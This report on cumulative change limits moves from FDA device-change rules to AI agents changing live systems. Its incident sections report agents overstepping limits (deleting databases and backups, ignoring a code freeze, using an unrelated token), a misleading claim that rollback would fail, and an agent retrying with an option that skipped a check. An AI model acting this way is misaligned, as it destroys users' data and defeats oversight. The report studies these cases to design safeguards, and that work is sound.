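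The difficulty is deciding what to compare a change with. FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) advises manufacturers to compare the changed device each time with the version in its most recently cleared 510(k), however many smaller changes they have made since. The manufacturer should submit a new 510(k) if the cumulative effect of those changes reaches the legal threshold, and must otherwise document them.

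Suppose a heart monitor sounds its alarm five seconds after detecting a dangerous rhythm, and five software updates each add one second. Each update is only slightly slower than the one before, but after the fifth the delay is ten seconds, twice that of the cleared device. The manufacturer has to consider whether a delay that long could harm a patient.

Manufacturers should also assess simultaneous changes both separately and together. When a new 510(k) becomes necessary, it should describe the changes that triggered it and earlier small ones of the kind that the original submission would have covered. The reviewer therefore sees many of the changes made between submissions, though the FDA doesn't expect manufacturers to report every minor component change, such as a different resistor.

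FDA still lists this 2017 guidance as final. It isn't binding, but the legal threshold behind it is. A new version of the quality rules that require manufacturers to document changes took effect on 2 February 2026. FDA describes the old and new rules as substantially similar in a note on the companion guidance, *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017).

The manufacturer makes the comparison, so it can still persuade itself that a total is minor. The comparison also starts again with each clearance. A device can change by just under the threshold, gain clearance for some other reason and then change again. It can end up far from the version the FDA first saw, although the agency will have had a chance to examine it along the way.

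Review load has limited how strict these rules can be. According to the law firm Sidley (2017), in 2011 the FDA issued a draft update of its 1997 guidance on changes. Industry objected that the number of submissions would rise exponentially. In 2012 Congress took the unusual step of withdrawing the draft by law, so the forecast was never tested.

### Changes approved before the device is sold

The FDA also has a form of standard change. In December 2022 Congress gave it explicit authority to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The plan describes future modifications that would otherwise need a new submission, and the manufacturer can then make them without one. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) sets out what a plan should contain for devices that use AI, whose manufacturers may want to retrain the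 model on new data.

A plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists each planned change. The modification protocol gives the tests, the results the device must achieve and the steps for releasing the update. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks. FDA recommends including only a limited number of specific modifications that the manufacturer can test. The manufacturer will probably need a new submission if it makes a listed modification without following the protocol, and will usually need one to change the plan itself.

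The impact assessment should also cover the combined effect of all the planned modifications and explain how they interact, according to StarFish Medical, a medical device design company. The FDA Group, a consultancy, describes a similar requirement in the FDA's draft guidance for devices more generally. If a plan lists five optional modifications, the device can end up in only 32 states, and reviewers can consider the riskiest of them before anyone makes a change. The shop's scanner template has no such limit, because engineers can keep using it until it expires.

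Some plans allow an unlimited number of possible end states. Their modifications can include repeated retraining, and the FDA will consider updates that software makes automatically, though it suggests setting boundaries for them. Safety then depends on whether the tests compare each new model with a fixed standard or only with its predecessor.

When a manufacturer compares a new device with one that has a plan in a new 510(k), the law also requires it to use the version that existed before any changes under the plan. A modified version can serve as the basis for comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission. That submission should summarise the modifications made under the plan so that the FDA can understand the current device, but the FDA doesn't intend to judge the adequacy of those modifications again.

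| | FedRAMP's notification rules | FDA's approach to modified devices |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for judging a change | Its own effect on security | The difference from the last cleared version |
| Small changes | Exempt from notification if routine | Documented by the manufacturer |
| Effect of a large total | None | A new submission once the total passes the legal threshold |
| Advance approval | For routine work under procedures that agencies have assessed | For listed modifications with set tests |
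| Who applies the rule first | The provider | The manufacturer |

The shop could adopt the FDA's fixed comparison without the paperwork, since most of the shop's changes can't injure anyone and an engineer can reverse many of them in minutes.

### Gaming, arbitrary scores and ignored alarms

People will try to stay under any threshold. If the shop counted one point per change record, an engineer could put twenty scanner rules in one record and use only one point. This would encourage engineers to combine small changes and discourage them from splitting large ones, even though the evidence supports small releases. Counting points for each rule, computer or setting keeps the total the same however the engineer groups the work.

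An engineer could also assign a change to a different system or describe it as a type of change with a lower score. Software should therefore identify the affected systems and calculate the score from the commands or files themselves, and someone should check a random sample. Google's example policy covers a similar problem, wrongly classified errors. According to Thurgood, if monitoring wrongly classified errors that would have used up the budget, the team must work on reliability as if those errors had counted. If wrongly classified errors used up the budget but no users were affected, the team may carry on with other work. The chief technology officer settles disputes.

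The scores are somewhat arbitrary, since nobody can prove that a changed timeout deserves 3 points and not 2. Better statistics may not solve this. The FDA says traditional statistical methods can't determine the probability of a software failure, because software faults are built into the program and don't occur at random like failures from worn parts. If a manufacturer can't estimate how likely harm is, the FDA's guidance is to base the risk estimate on severity alone. Points should likewise depend mainly on how far a failure would spread and how hard it would be to undo. A run of successful changes shouldn't lower them, as it did at Rogers.

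The shop can also test its scores on old records before relying on them. It can run the algorithm over the past year's changes, count the reviews that would have been triggered, and check whether the systems that later failed would have been flagged. If doubling one score greatly changes which systems go to review, that score should be reconsidered. The test is weak evidence about rare disasters, since a single year may contain none. The scores also need a revision date, which Google's example policy set about a year after its approval.

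A poor score does limited harm because the total is used only to choose who reviews a change, not to judge whether it is safe. A score that is too high wastes half an hour of a reviewer's time. A score that is too low is more serious, but the fixed comparison and the rules for the resulting state may still catch the problem.

In 2021, a Google program that trims unused computing resources received wrong figures about a critical service and calculated that the service needed far less than it was using. The system held the reduction for several weeks so that someone could intervene but, according to the USENIX article, never sent a notification that the reduction was pending. When the delay ended, the program applied the reduction and caused a significant outage.

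The delay gave no protection because the change went ahead by default. Under a cumulative limit, a held change should stay held until a named person decides. If that person doesn't reply within a few hours, the software should pass the request to somebody else, because messages can go unread, as 97 emails did at Knight Capital.

Blocking a change creates pressure to get around the block, so there has to be a legitimate exception. Hilton and colleagues describe a "silver bullet", a limited right for product managers to release a critical feature during a freeze. Using one counts as a failure and leads to a written analysis of why it was needed. The shop could allow something similar when a held change can't wait, but keep the points on the total so that the review still happens.

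Reviewers will also stop paying attention if the reviews never find anything. The shop should record how often a review leads someone to alter, delay or refuse a change, or to undo an earlier one. If 60 reviews in a row lead to none of these, the 95% upper bound on the share of useful reviews is just under 5%, by the formula for clean runs. The manager could then raise the threshold, but she should first check whether engineers have been tidying up their systems before the total reaches it.

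## What has happened when AI agents changed production systems

In most of the published accidents with AI agents, an agent had enough access to do something destructive and did it with a single command that nobody had to approve first. Cumulative limits address a more complicated problem, in which each change looks harmless on its own.

### Amazon's cost tool

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, let an AI coding tool called Kiro change the live system behind Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their AWS spending. Kiro deleted the system's environment (the set of resources it runs on) and rebuilt it. The interruption lasted 13 hours, according to a February 2026 Financial Times report that cited four people familiar with the case.

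Employees told the newspaper that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave the tools the same permissions. Engineers normally need a second person's approval for such changes, but these engineers didn't. Amazon replied that by default Kiro asks for authorisation before any action, but that this engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

In a public statement, Amazon blamed user error, saying that someone had misconfigured a role and that this could have happened with any developer tool or with manual work. The event affected one service in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon has since required peer review for production access and added other safeguards. A spokesperson confirmed the interruption to Reuters.

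The two accounts mostly agree on the facts and differ mainly over who or what to blame. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand, but the role only made the deletion possible, and Kiro carried it out instead of a repair. Amazon's remedy also suggests that the missing safeguard was a second approval, which peer review restores. Rebuilding a live environment from scratch would be a normal change in most organisations, and a reviewer would have asked how long customers would be without the service.

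Employees also described an earlier outage involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon first told the newspaper that "both instances" were user error and that the second did not affect a customer-facing AWS service. It later called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the outage was in an internal system, but Amazon did not give enough detail to show whether it was.

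### The March outages and the disputed sign-off rule

Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week of March 2026, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). In the worst, shoppers couldn't check out or see prices for about six hours. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge, asked staff to attend a weekly operations meeting for a "deep dive". The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* described a briefing note for that meeting, and CNBC also saw internal documents. Amazon disputes much of what the two outlets reported.

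| Question | Press reports of internal documents | Amazon's public account |
|---|---|---|
| Did AI cause the outages? | "Gen-AI assisted changes" were one factor in a "trend of incidents" | One incident involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code |
| What went wrong? | Engineers were using AI in new ways without established safeguards | An engineer followed wrong advice, and Amazon's systems let the error spread too far |
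| Is there a new approval rule? | Junior and mid-level engineers need a more senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes | No |

Amazon made its denials in a statement and in replies to Fortune magazine, which Rogelberg (2026) reported in *‘Proceed with caution’*. Amazon also says the Financial Times corrected some of its first claims. According to Roytburg, the newspaper saw two versions of the briefing document, and the reference to AI was deleted from the later one before the meeting. Without the incident records, an outsider can't tell whether the deletion corrected a mistake or hid something embarrassing.

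NDTV, citing Business Insider's account of internal documents, described a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 critical retail systems, which requires engineers to get two reviews and document changes before releasing them. If those rules apply to every change to these systems, Amazon could be tightening approval considerably without a rule specifically for AI, which may partly reconcile the two sides. CNBC also reported that Treadwell planned to add "controlled friction" to releases affecting the most critical parts of the shopping site.

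The one incident that Amazon does connect with AI is unusual because no agent touched the live system. An engineer acted on advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Old procedures often cause this problem, which is why change templates need expiry dates. A person who opened the wiki page might have noticed its age, but the tool's answer could easily have looked current.

### Replit's agent and the code freeze

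In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, a company whose tools write and run programs from plain-language instructions. He had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change anything, and told the agent about it. The agent still ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he tried one and recovered the data.

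The freeze was only an instruction in the conversation. The agent still had access to the live database, so nothing stopped the command when it failed to follow that instruction. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. He also promised a mode in which the agent could plan work without changing anything.

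Lemkin published the exchanges as they happened, so this case is unusually well documented, though mostly from his side.

### A course website deleted with its backups

Alexey Grigorev founded DataTalks.Club, whose courses have taught data engineering to more than 100,000 people. Early in 2026 he wanted to move a second website to AWS. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, in his newsletter alexeyondata, describes his cautious plan to move the existing pages, move the domain's address records, put the new version on a subdomain, and switch the main address only when everything worked.

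The coder was using Terraform and Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing and running code. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, traces the accident to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, which left the automation unable to tell live resources from duplicates it could safely delete. According to Tom's Hardware, the agent then obtained Terraform's state file and ran a "destroy" operation, which deletes every resource listed in that file.

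The list included the course platform as well as the new site, so both disappeared, along with two and a half years of records and the database snapshots that Grigorev had counted on as backups. AWS support staff helped him restore the data within about a day.

Grigorev told readers that he had "over-relied on the AI agent". He had let it make and execute the changes from start to finish, which removed the checks that should have prevented the deletion. Claude Code can be set to ask before it acts, but some programmers prefer to let it run to save time. Grigorev has since added deletion protection and a periodic test of restoring the database, and he now pays AWS 10% more.

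### PocketOS and the borrowed token

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In April 2026 its founder, Crane, reported that an AI agent had deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.

The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. It used a token (a password for programs) that it found in an unrelated file. Somebody had created the token to manage web domains, and PocketOS hadn't realised it could also delete live data. Railway's interface didn't ask for confirmation, and Railway kept the volume's backups in the same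 volume.

Crane says the agent afterwards wrote a "confession" listing the safety rules it had violated. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* cautions that part of the story rests on what the chatbot wrote about itself. A model's explanation after the event is newly generated text, not a record of why it ran the command. Railway's log of the request would be better evidence. PocketOS eventually got its data back.

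In a worse case from July 2026, Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, Antipov (2026) reports on the Russian news site SecurityLab. The article's title begins «База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"). The developer's backups saved only part of the data. Antipov draws a lesson about the harm unlimited permissions can cause.

### Test work that reached live data

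In the last four cases, the person in charge thought the agent was doing something other than changing a live system. Lemkin had frozen his application, Grigorev was setting up a different website, PocketOS had given its agent a job in staging, and the agent in the July case treated the live database as a test copy. The first step in sorting a change is to decide whether it is a change at all, and each of these alterations would have been missed there. For example, nobody would have opened a change record or asked a board about cleaning up duplicates.

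A better form or a stricter board would therefore have done little for these people. The live system has to block the command, whatever the person or agent believes they are working on. A token limited to domains would have done this at PocketOS, and deletion protection on the database would have done it for Grigorev.

The back-out plans failed in a similar way. Grigorev's snapshots and PocketOS's volume backups both depended on the thing they were meant to protect. A reviewer who asked how to undo the change would have heard that there were backups, but the same command that made the change deleted them. A useful follow-up question is whether the person or agent making the change can also delete the backups.

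### One large action or many small ones

In all of these cases in which an agent acted directly, the damage came from one large action that someone's permissions should not have allowed, so keeping a running total of small changes would not have helped. The retail incident that Amazon connects with AI doesn't seem to have come from an accumulation of small changes either, since Amazon says an engineer followed one piece of bad advice.

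Grigorev's accident comes closest. *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, an interview on the website of Rootly, which sells incident management software, describes "a chain of small, reasonable-sounding decisions" that ended in the destroy command. Keeping two websites under one Terraform configuration and clearing up duplicates were each reasonable but, like the shop's two firewall rules, dangerous in combination. However, no change authority had ever reviewed the whole system, so there was no reviewed baseline to move away from, and one command still did all the damage.

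In none of these cases did an agent move a system far from its reviewed baseline through many individually approved changes. There is little reason to expect news reports of such cases yet. A company notices a missing database within minutes and can identify the command that deleted it, but a system that has moved too far from its baseline may work normally for months, and when it does fail, investigators will probably blame the last change.

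Larger collections of incidents also leave out accumulated changes that haven't yet caused an incident, and would do so even if they were complete. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the data security company Cyera, counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells products meant to prevent such damage, so it benefits from a long list.

Agents could accumulate changes quickly. The shop's engineers took eleven months to bring the checkout's wait below ten seconds. An agent told to speed up the checkout could use the same template eleven times in an afternoon and stay within the template's limits each time. The problem might not show up until a busy Saturday weeks later.

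### More changes for the same reviewers

The evidence on volume is stronger than the evidence on accumulation. In July 2026, He and colleagues reported that pull requests from 802 developers had risen to 2.09 times their baseline. A pull request isn't yet a change to a production system, so the figure is a better measure of demand for review than of live changes.

With 2.09 times as many pull requests, reviewers who spend the same total time as before can give each one 48% of the time it used to get, while reviewing as thoroughly as before takes about twice as long. A senior engineer who signs off four changes a day from each of five colleagues, at 15 minutes per change, would spend five hours a day on reviews. At the higher volume, that would rise to almost ten and a half hours, so the sign-off rule that Amazon denies having would be hard to keep up without more senior engineers or quicker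 reviews.

Making more changes also raises the chance of at least one failure, even when each change is just as reliable. If each change has a 0.1% chance of failing, going from 1,000 to 2,090 changes a year raises that chance from 63% to 88%.

Quality may not stay the same. Nolan collects several findings on this:

| Source | Finding | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| CodeRabbit | AI-written code in 470 public pull requests had about 1.7 times as many issues as human-written code | It sells code review |
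| Apiiro | Developers using AI introduced about ten times as many security issues | It sells security software, and developers who write more code will also introduce more issues |
| METR, which evaluates AI systems | Human reviewers would have rejected half of the AI solutions that passed a prominent coding test | A test score is not a record of live failures |

These findings date from 2025 and early 2026, and newer models may do better. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. METR's result matters most for change management because some organisations use automated checks as a change authority, and a pass may show only that the code does what the test measures.

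In 2025, DORA found that AI speeds up delivery but often makes it less stable. This may be because the number of changes grows faster than people's ability to check them, but teams that adopted AI quickly may also have been taking other risks.

Experienced engineers seem to do much of the extra work. Nolan cites a July 2025 survey by the cloud company Fastly, in which nearly 30% of senior developers said that fixing AI output used up most of the time it had saved them, compared with 17% of junior developers. This may be because seniors get harder repairs, or because juniors don't notice what needs repairing. An engineer at Amazon told Nolan that people were coming to rely on AI so much that "they stop reviewing the code altogether".

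Adding human approval to every step doesn't solve this. Hembree (2026) reports in *Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Fails* that, according to Amazon's top security engineer, human approval of AI actions breaks down under repetition because people aren't consistent. Morgan Stanley's engineers had fallen into the same habit with their risk questions. Someone who approves two hundred harmless commands from an agent in a day is less likely to notice that the next one deletes a database.

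Some companies have also encouraged the volume. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon had a target for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. By October, Amazon's engineering leaders were warning staff about such measures. In a memo, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), they called counts of AI use, code changes and reviews "deeply flawed" because they are disconnected from what matters and could do harm as targets. They added that Amazon isn't dropping the counts because they have so far correlated well with useful results.

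## Pre-approved changes for AI agents

Asking a person to approve every command doesn't work well when an agent issues hundreds a day. With standard changes, an agent could instead follow an approved procedure without asking each time. Much of the practice carries over easily to agents, but some parts depend on a person doing the work.

### Choosing a template and running it

Suppose the online shop lets an agent use its scanner template. The warehouse manager sends a request with an asset number. The agent reads it, selects the template and supplies the scanner's address. A script then checks the values, saves the firewall's configuration, adds the rule, runs the tests and deletes the rule if a test fails. The agent can start this script but has no password for the firewall. If the request is for a range of addresses, the script rejects it and opens a normal change for a person to review.

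Du, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, recommend a similar division for the X-ray instruments at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. To take images, an agent gives one tool the locations and scan steps, and the tool moves the motors, controls the shutters and collects the data. The tool also enforces the operating limits, because the researchers advise against relying on the agent for physical safety. They deliberately keep low-level access as an exception for diagnosis and setup.

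An agent that writes its own procedures needs more supervision than one that chooses among approved ones. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of research on automated IT operations, concludes that tests of model-written playbooks (scripted repair procedures) have shown that they work, but not that they are safe in production. Its strongest comparison is Narya, a system that predates current agents, took preventive action within set bounds, and has fifteen months of production results. An agent can still draft a template if the draft goes through the same approval and clean runs as anyone else's.

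A fixed procedure doesn't stop an agent from choosing the wrong template. For example, restarting a healthy server interrupts customers even if the agent follows every step correctly. A template for agents therefore needs a trigger that the agent can't produce, such as a monitoring alert or a request from a named manager.

The script should also check conditions just before it runs. Google Cloud says that rolling back a program is generally safe but can be unsafe in some states of the system. *AI in SRE*, by Google's reliability engineers, describes a risk check on every action an agent proposes, which considers the time of day, other releases in progress, active incidents and the error budget. Diverting traffic from a group of machines, for example, might be low-risk on an ordinary afternoon but high-risk during a regional peak.

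### A new model has to qualify again

Suppose the agent has used the scanner template fifty times without a failure, which puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at 5.8%. Then the supplier replaces the model. The script hasn't changed, so there is still good evidence that it adds rules correctly. But the fifty runs are little evidence that the new model will read a badly worded request as the old one did.

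A clean record applies only to the combination of procedure, operator and environment that produced it, so a new model version should not work unsupervised until it has qualified again. The shop can start by giving the new model the shop's last 100 requests, including those that engineers refused, and comparing its choices with the engineers' choices without running anything. If it gets all 100 right, the upper bound on its error rate is about 3% for requests of that kind. A person should then approve its first few live runs, because old requests don't show how it will handle new ones.

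The model is only one part of the operator. AWS's *What's new* lists changes to AWS DevOps Agent, which investigates outages. Since 30 July 2026, users have been able to choose a Smart, Balanced or Fast model for each chat. On 27 August, AWS began automatically storing what the agent had learned about a customer's systems as memory. On 4 September, the agent also began recording lessons from users' corrections. These features may well improve the agent's work, but two engineers who give it the same instruction on the same afternoon may be using different models, and its memories may differ between the first run and the fiftieth.

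The change record should therefore include the model, its instructions and the version of its memory. For pre-approved work, the simplest approach is to freeze the memory between reviews. Du and colleagues let agents propose updates to shared knowledge and skills, but the updates take effect only after testing, expert review and approval, and they must be reversible.

AWS's guidance for organisations that run agents, *AGENTOPS07-BP03 Augment change management to accommodate technical improvements and business requirements*, similarly treats prompt edits, new tools and model upgrades as changes in their own right, sorted by technical scope and business impact. A rewording with no business impact passes quickly, while a new tool with compliance implications gets a full review. But even a small rewording can alter which template an agent chooses. Replaying old requests after every edit would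 test for this with little effort.

A shop also has to keep records for each procedure, because a large total may include little evidence about any one of them. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2026) studied an agent that worked with human operators and their written procedures at Amazon Web Services over 17 weeks and 232 production incidents. If a shop had 232 clean runs of a single procedure, the upper bound on that procedure's failure rate would be 1.3%. If those runs were spread evenly over ten procedures, the bound for each would be about 12%.

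### Limiting the number of runs

A pre-approved change template written for engineers may not limit how often the change can be run, because an engineer's working day already does. A person who needs twenty minutes per run can complete at most 24 runs in an eight-hour day, while an agent that needs thirty seconds can complete 2,880 in 24 hours. If each run has a 0.1% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure in a day rises from 2.4% to 94% under the same template.

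An agent can also repeat a mistake much faster than a person would. It could add a hundred faulty rules before the first complaint, while an engineer with the same misunderstanding would probably hear about her first faulty rule before she had added ten more.

Before an agent uses a template, the organization should add hourly and daily limits on runs, and a waiting period between runs long enough for any harm from the last one to show. The change software has to enforce these limits because an agent can lose track of an instruction in a long conversation.

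*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes such limits in a system for repairing a large cloud network. The system restricts how often agents may act and how many devices they may affect at once. If the failure rate for one category of incident passes a threshold, the system automatically reduces agents' authority in that category. If failures rise across all categories, it can return every agent to giving advice only.

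### Sorting changes and declaring emergencies

An AI agent shouldn't classify its own changes. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident from Anthropic's internal log in which an agent's deployment failed a preliminary check and the agent retried with an option that skipped the check. If that agent could also choose the change type, it might relabel a refused normal change as standard to get it through.

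The software that receives a change should sort it by its commands and values, ignoring the agent's explanation, and send a person anything that doesn't match a template. Anthropic follows this principle in auto mode, where a second model, called a classifier, decides whether a command may run. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's comments or the results its tools return, so the agent can't argue it into a bad decision.

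The classifier still missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but treated weak evidence, such as an earlier approval of a similar command, as consent. Du and colleagues address this problem with the rule that an approval in an agent's memory never replaces the authorisation record. The shop can apply this rule by having its software look up each approval and check that it covers the system and values in the requested change.

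Only a named person should declare an emergency. An agent that investigates outages deals with urgent situations all day, so it could justify using the emergency route in nearly every task. It can still alert people, diagnose the fault and prepare a repair. For nights when nobody answers the phone, the shop can approve a few containment measures in advance, such as restarting one of its eight web servers or returning traffic to the database that handled it an hour ago. These are standard changes with their own limits on use, so the agent can make them without emergency powers.

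### Counting across sessions and agents

A cumulative limit fails if each agent keeps its own count, because agents often lose their working memory when a session ends, and they divide long tasks among themselves. AWS's custom agents, for example, automatically hand work to a subagent when their working memory is nearly full.

Microsoft's reliability agent for its Azure cloud keeps some controls in place when it delegates tasks to child agents. According to *Agent Hooks*, a child agent works under its parent's approval mode and the organisation's general checks on tools. A child agent can't ask a person for permission, so the software blocks a command if a check requires approval. But four child agents that each stay within a limit can still exceed it in total, just as four engineers could.

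The shop already keeps its running total for each affected system rather than for each person or agent making changes. For agents, the total also has to be stored outside their memory and include every agent's changes in every session.

### Twenty moves of 5%

Suppose the shop is replacing its order database gradually, and a software switch sends each customer to either the old database or the new one. The CAB has approved a template that lets an agent move up to 5% of all customer traffic at a time. After each move, a script monitors the error rate for half an hour and reverses the move if the rate exceeds 0.1%.

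For example, an engineer asks an AI agent to move customers to a new database. The agent makes twenty moves, one every half hour from 8.00 to 17.30, and the migration is complete by 18.00. Each move is a valid use of a pre-approved change and passes its tests, but nobody has reviewed the migration.

The new database can handle 600 queries a second. Monday's traffic never exceeds 300, so the script detects no problem. On Saturday the shop receives 1,000 a second and the new database fails. The back-out step may not help, because the shop has tested it by returning only 5% of customers.

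Suppose the change software gives each move one point per percentage point of traffic and holds any change that would take either database's seven-day total above 15 points.

| Time | Share of traffic on the new database | Points in the past seven days | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.00 | 5% | 5 | Goes ahead |
| 8.30 | 10% | 10 | Goes ahead |
| 9.00 | 15% | 15 | Goes ahead |
| 9.30 | 20% if approved | 20 if approved | Held for a person |

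The fourth request is only for a move from 15% to 20%, which would look minor by itself. The software instead shows the reviewer the whole difference from the reviewed baseline, along with the goal the engineer gave the agent:

| | Reviewed baseline | Now | After this move | After the whole task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of traffic on the new database | 0% | 15% | 20% | 100% |
| Queries a second on the new database at Saturday's peak | 0 | 150 | 200 | 1,000 |
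| Queries a second the new database can handle | 600 | 600 | 600 | 600 |

The reviewer can see that the new database will be too small. She might let the agent continue to 50%, or 500 queries a second at peak, and treat the rest as a normal change that must wait for a larger server and a test of the full back-out.

The last column matters because reviews can also be split into small steps. If she approved only the fourth move and reset the baseline to 20%, the software would stop the agent again at the eighth, twelfth, sixteenth and twentieth moves. She would see a 20-point difference five times in one day, and might approve the migration piece by piece without considering the whole.

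Like any rolling window, the seven-day limit also misses changes that accumulate slowly. An agent that makes three moves a week stays within the limit and finishes the migration six weeks after it began. The agent could do this without trying to evade review, since waiting a week is an obvious way to finish the task if the software's refusal message includes the seven-day limit.

The shop's limit of 100 points since the last full review would not catch this either, because twenty moves of five points total exactly 100, which doesn't exceed the limit. As with the checkout's wait, the solution is to limit the result directly. The software can hold any move that would put the new database's share more than 15 percentage points above the reviewed share, however long the agent takes.

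### What developers have built

AWS and Microsoft have each built part of this arrangement. On 25 August 2026, AWS gave its DevOps Agent "directed actions", which let it change customers' systems. Actions that create or modify resources are off by default, and a person has to approve each one. AWS's account activity log records who approved each action.

*I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations* (Takayama, 2026), an engineer's early test of the feature, quotes AWS's guide to the feature's limits. The customer gives the agent a role whose permissions limit what it can do. The standard policy for that role is broad, excluding mainly the services that manage identities and credentials. For each approved action, however, AWS issues temporary credentials that cover only that operation and the resources involved. It does so only if the operation is on a list AWS maintains.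 The agent will not delete resources even if the operator approves.

Takayama tested the agent on two faults in a demonstration system. In the first, he removed the firewall rule that let an application reach its database. The agent worked out a repair but couldn't carry it out, because adding a firewall rule wasn't on AWS's list. In the second, the network lacked a route. The agent asked for approval, added the route, and the application recovered. Two trials are too few to measure reliability, but they show that the list restricts the agent in practice and can rule out an obvious repair.

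Azure's agent has much wider scope. According to Microsoft's *Execute mitigations*, if it has the permissions, it can run any command in Azure's command-line tool, including one that grants someone a new role. Microsoft's *Run Modes* says that a person approves each change to Azure's infrastructure in Review mode, while in Autonomous mode the agent acts and reports afterwards. Review mode doesn't cover other actions, such as sending emails, unless the customer adds separate rules.

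In October 2025, Microsoft wrote that by default the agent never changed Azure resources without a person's explicit approval. New agents still start in Review mode, but *Run Modes* now lists Autonomous as the default for incident response plans and scheduled tasks. The same page recommends Review for production incidents, so a customer who keeps a response plan's default setting may be going against Microsoft's advice.

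Customers can narrow the agent's scope. Microsoft's *Tool access policies* explains how to allow or deny particular tools or require approval for them. An administrator can write a custom check that overrides even a general ban, though the system logs every override.

| System | What the agent may do | When a person approves |
|---|---|---|
| AWS DevOps Agent | Operations on AWS's list, excluding deletions | Every change |
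| Azure's agent in Review mode | Any Azure command its permissions allow | Every change to Azure infrastructure |
| Azure's agent in Autonomous mode | Any Azure command its permissions allow | No individual changes, unless the customer adds rules |
| A standard change for agents | Approved templates, with set values and limits | The template, and any change outside it |

AWS limits the kinds of operation an agent can perform and still asks for approval of every change. In Autonomous mode, Azure doesn't ask for approval and leaves customers to list the permitted operations themselves. Microsoft describes this mode as "pre‑approved sub‑agents" carrying out actions, so the approval covers the agent rather than the procedure, whereas a standard change also needs a fixed procedure.

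The network system that Malik describes is closer to that. It turns engineers' past repairs into playbooks with preconditions, steps and checks, tests them against historical data, and gives agents more freedom to use them as results accumulate. He lists five measures for promotion, including the success rate and how often people override the agent, but doesn't make promotion depend on keeping the same model. At his highest level, an agent can refine its own procedures, which would remove the separation between a template's author and its approver.

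Malik reports that the system resolved over 90% of well-understood kinds of incidents without human help, and that under 5% of its repairs were unnecessary. He also reports no critical incidents and no repairs that affected customers. Malik is a Microsoft employee, and he doesn't say how many incidents the system handled. That number matters because a record without failures is far stronger evidence after 3,000 repairs than after 59.

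For its own use of the Azure agent, Microsoft reports more than 1,300 agents, over 35,000 incidents mitigated and more than 20,000 engineering hours saved every month. These figures come from a product announcement and don't include how many repairs failed or made things worse.

Service-management guidance offers less so far. According to ITSM.tools, PeopleCert has produced a volume on AI governance that is separate from the core ITIL books. In *The autonomous enterprise and the four pillars of platform control 2026 forecast* (2026), CNCF, an industry foundation for cloud software, proposes combining pre-approved blueprints with automatic limits, safety nets and manual review, but the forecast does not test the combination.

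### Approving requests by habit

Changes outside a template still go to a person, who may approve them without reading them. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Like a CAB's approval rate, these figures don't prove carelessness, because most requests were probably harmless.

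A controlled study that Anthropic commissioned is better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for coding sessions and replaced one permission request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and fell to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

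The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than an engineer on a live system. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. But the gap is large, and the testers stopped only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier let through. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

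Habit also undermines a common way of choosing what to pre-approve. Microsoft suggests watching the agent's recommendations for two to four weeks, then switching the patterns that people always approve to Autonomous mode. If one proposal in ten of some kind is dangerous, and the reviewer catches 13.6% of the dangerous ones, she has a 76% chance of approving twenty in a row, even though two of the twenty would be dangerous on average. The shop should count the runs that someone has checked afterwards, not the approvals.

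Users who tire of approval requests also write their own pre-approvals. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had created rules that let some commands run without a request. Many of these rules allowed any Python or JavaScript program to run, which in practice allows almost anything. Such broad rules work like change templates with no limits on scope, and auto mode does not apply them.

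The usual reply is that people would pay more attention to fewer, larger and better-described requests. Anthropic's figures give this some support, since users reject 39% of Claude's plans but only 3% of individual commands. But a user may reject a plan because she prefers another design, so the 39% doesn't measure how often people notice danger. A direct test would be to hide the same dangerous step in a plan and in a command, which Anthropic's study didn't do.

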